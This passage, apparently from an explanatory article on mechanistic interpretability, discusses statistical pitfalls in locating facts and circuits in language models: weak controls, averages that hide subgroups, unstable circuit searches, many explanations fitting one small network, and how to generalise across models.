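| Held-out prompts | A lucky result on the search prompts | Anything both sets share, such as a template or a common answer |
| Random neurons | Damage that changing any neuron would cause | A general role, such as signalling that the answer is a city |
| Neurons that the same search finds for another fact | Most such general roles | A role shared by a few related facts |
| One intervention strength, fixed in advance | Success from trying several strengths | Whether the model ever reaches that strength by itself |

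Random neurons are often too easy a comparison, because a search selected the chosen neuron as the best of many candidates. A fairer control repeats the search on data with shuffled answers and tests the top-scoring neuron. Neurons found for another fact, such as the wrong cells in the entity-cell injections, are also a fairer control because they too came from a search. The entity-cell study could have avoided inflating its results by choosing the injection strength on half of the questions and testing it on the other half.

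### Averages that match no individual prompt

An average over many prompts can point to a layer that matters most for none of them. In this invented example, half of the facts have their largest tracing effect at layer 10 and half at layer 14:

| Layer | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
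| 16 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The average peaks at layer 12. More prompts would make the average more precise without revealing the two groups.

Restoring several layers at once makes it more likely that the average plot will peak at a layer no individual fact uses. Suppose half of the facts depend only on layer 12 and the rest only on layer 18. A window covering layers 10 to 19 includes both, so the plot peaks around layer 15, which no fact uses. Meng and colleagues also used a ten-layer window, and Hase and colleagues found that many individual facts peaked away from the usual editing layers. A histogram of each fact's peak layer would show how common this mismatch is, although single traces are noisy.

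In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the same problem with circuits. They mixed equal parts of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They then searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit, keeping the top 5% of connections by average score. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserved, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit removed.

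| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A high score doesn't show that all the prompts use the same components. In the mixed circuit, which looks like one mechanism that handles both tasks, 15% of the connections came only from the addition circuit, 55% came only from the box circuit, and 28% were in both.

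Prompts for a single task can differ in the same way. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing sentence structure, difficulty or the kind of words. They tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 136 pairs across three models, allowing for sampling noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

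One-way transfer is ambiguous because one variant may just need extra steps. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual score patterns before averaging, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

### How much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much circuits change with the data and the search settings. It covered the John and Mary task, verb agreement and naming a later year, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, averages the estimates over prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

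One test used the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The researchers ran the search on 100 such datasets. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Overlap here means the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct connections across both.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts where the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
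|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The order of the rows is surprising, because two fresh samples should differ at least as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The paraphrase test left out verb agreement, so the averages do not all cover the same tasks. The averages are evidence that circuits vary, but they are weaker evidence that rewording changes circuits less than resampling does.

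The paper attributes much of the instability to variation in the effects themselves. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half its mean, and with a simpler gradient method it often exceeded the mean. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. The choice of connections is less stable than these averages because, as with knowledge neurons, it depends on a cutoff, and scores near the cutoff may differ by less than the standard error.

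Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet their answers differed from the model's about equally often (on 19% and 20% of prompts). The circuits for the John and Mary task also overlapped little, but each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their lack of overlap is weak evidence about the model.

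*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail even if its core is stable and only its peripheral connections vary.

### When several explanations fit equally well

More data can reduce sampling error, but it cannot show which of two explanations is right if both fit all the data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

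Setting B to 0 tests whether A alone is the circuit. The output still equals X, so A passes. B alone passes the equivalent test, and so do A and B together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but can't decide between A and B, and neither can testing more inputs.

A different intervention can separate these explanations. If X is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a language model, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

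In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search completely. The network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. When they described each neuron as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit.

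They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, and the fits held when the researchers changed the network's internal values and checked that the output changed as predicted.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 combinations of circuit and description with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. A language model is far larger but also has far more to learn, so we cannot infer from these trends how many explanations would fit one.

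The counts also overstate how different the explanations are, because a perfect circuit with an added connection that does nothing counts as a second perfect circuit. But the two algorithms for XOR do conflict, since they give different accounts of the steps between input and output.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Restoring any of these circuits recovered, on average, 96–97% of the model's normal preference for "Mary". A narrow confidence interval for one circuit's recovery shows that the recovery was measured precisely, but not that its heads are the only ones that could provide it.

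Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call for papers to state the assumptions that would let a result single out one mechanism. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They chose the ten deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. A second check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

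### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic explanation may not need to be the only one if it lets people predict and control a model. They point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

Another reply is that the explanations may agree at a more general level. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change, so researchers should treat the choice of neurons, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis to revise. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia support this view, since circuits with different connections did the same job. To check that their tests could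 detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished between them.

Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. Keeping them all raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits could therefore seem equally good because the evaluation had restored many of the connections that the search left out.

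How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. In the example with two copying units, either A or B alone can predict the output in normal use, but removing the information requires knowing about both, because deleting A leaves B intact. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing knowledge requires identifying its individual elements. A claim that a fact sits in one neuron needs evidence that identifies that individual neuron.

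### Prompts and models are both samples

A precise estimate of an effect in one model may reveal little about other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* compares this problem to one in psychology, where researchers have often generalised about human minds from studies of English speakers in Western countries. It is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be.

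If an effect has a variance of τ² between models and σ² between prompts, then testing M models on n different prompts each gives an average with a standard error of:

√(τ² ÷ M + σ² ÷ (M × n))

Suppose an effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between retrained copies of a model and 0.30 between prompts. Testing one copy on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.10, nearly all of it from the choice of copy. Testing five copies on 200 prompts each takes the same number of runs but reduces the standard error to about 0.05. A researcher with only one copy cannot estimate the variation between copies, so a confidence interval based on the prompts alone would be about ten times too narrow for a claim about the model design in general.

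The formula treats the models as independent draws from the population that the claim covers. Retrained copies come close to this for a claim about one design, but they provide no evidence about other designs. Published models are harder to treat this way because many share training data, design features or even weights. For such cases, Joshi and colleagues recommend work on transportability, a branch of causal inference that asks what two settings must have in common for an effect measured in one to hold in the other. They leave open whether such criteria can predict, before anyone makes an edit, which prompts it will carry over to.
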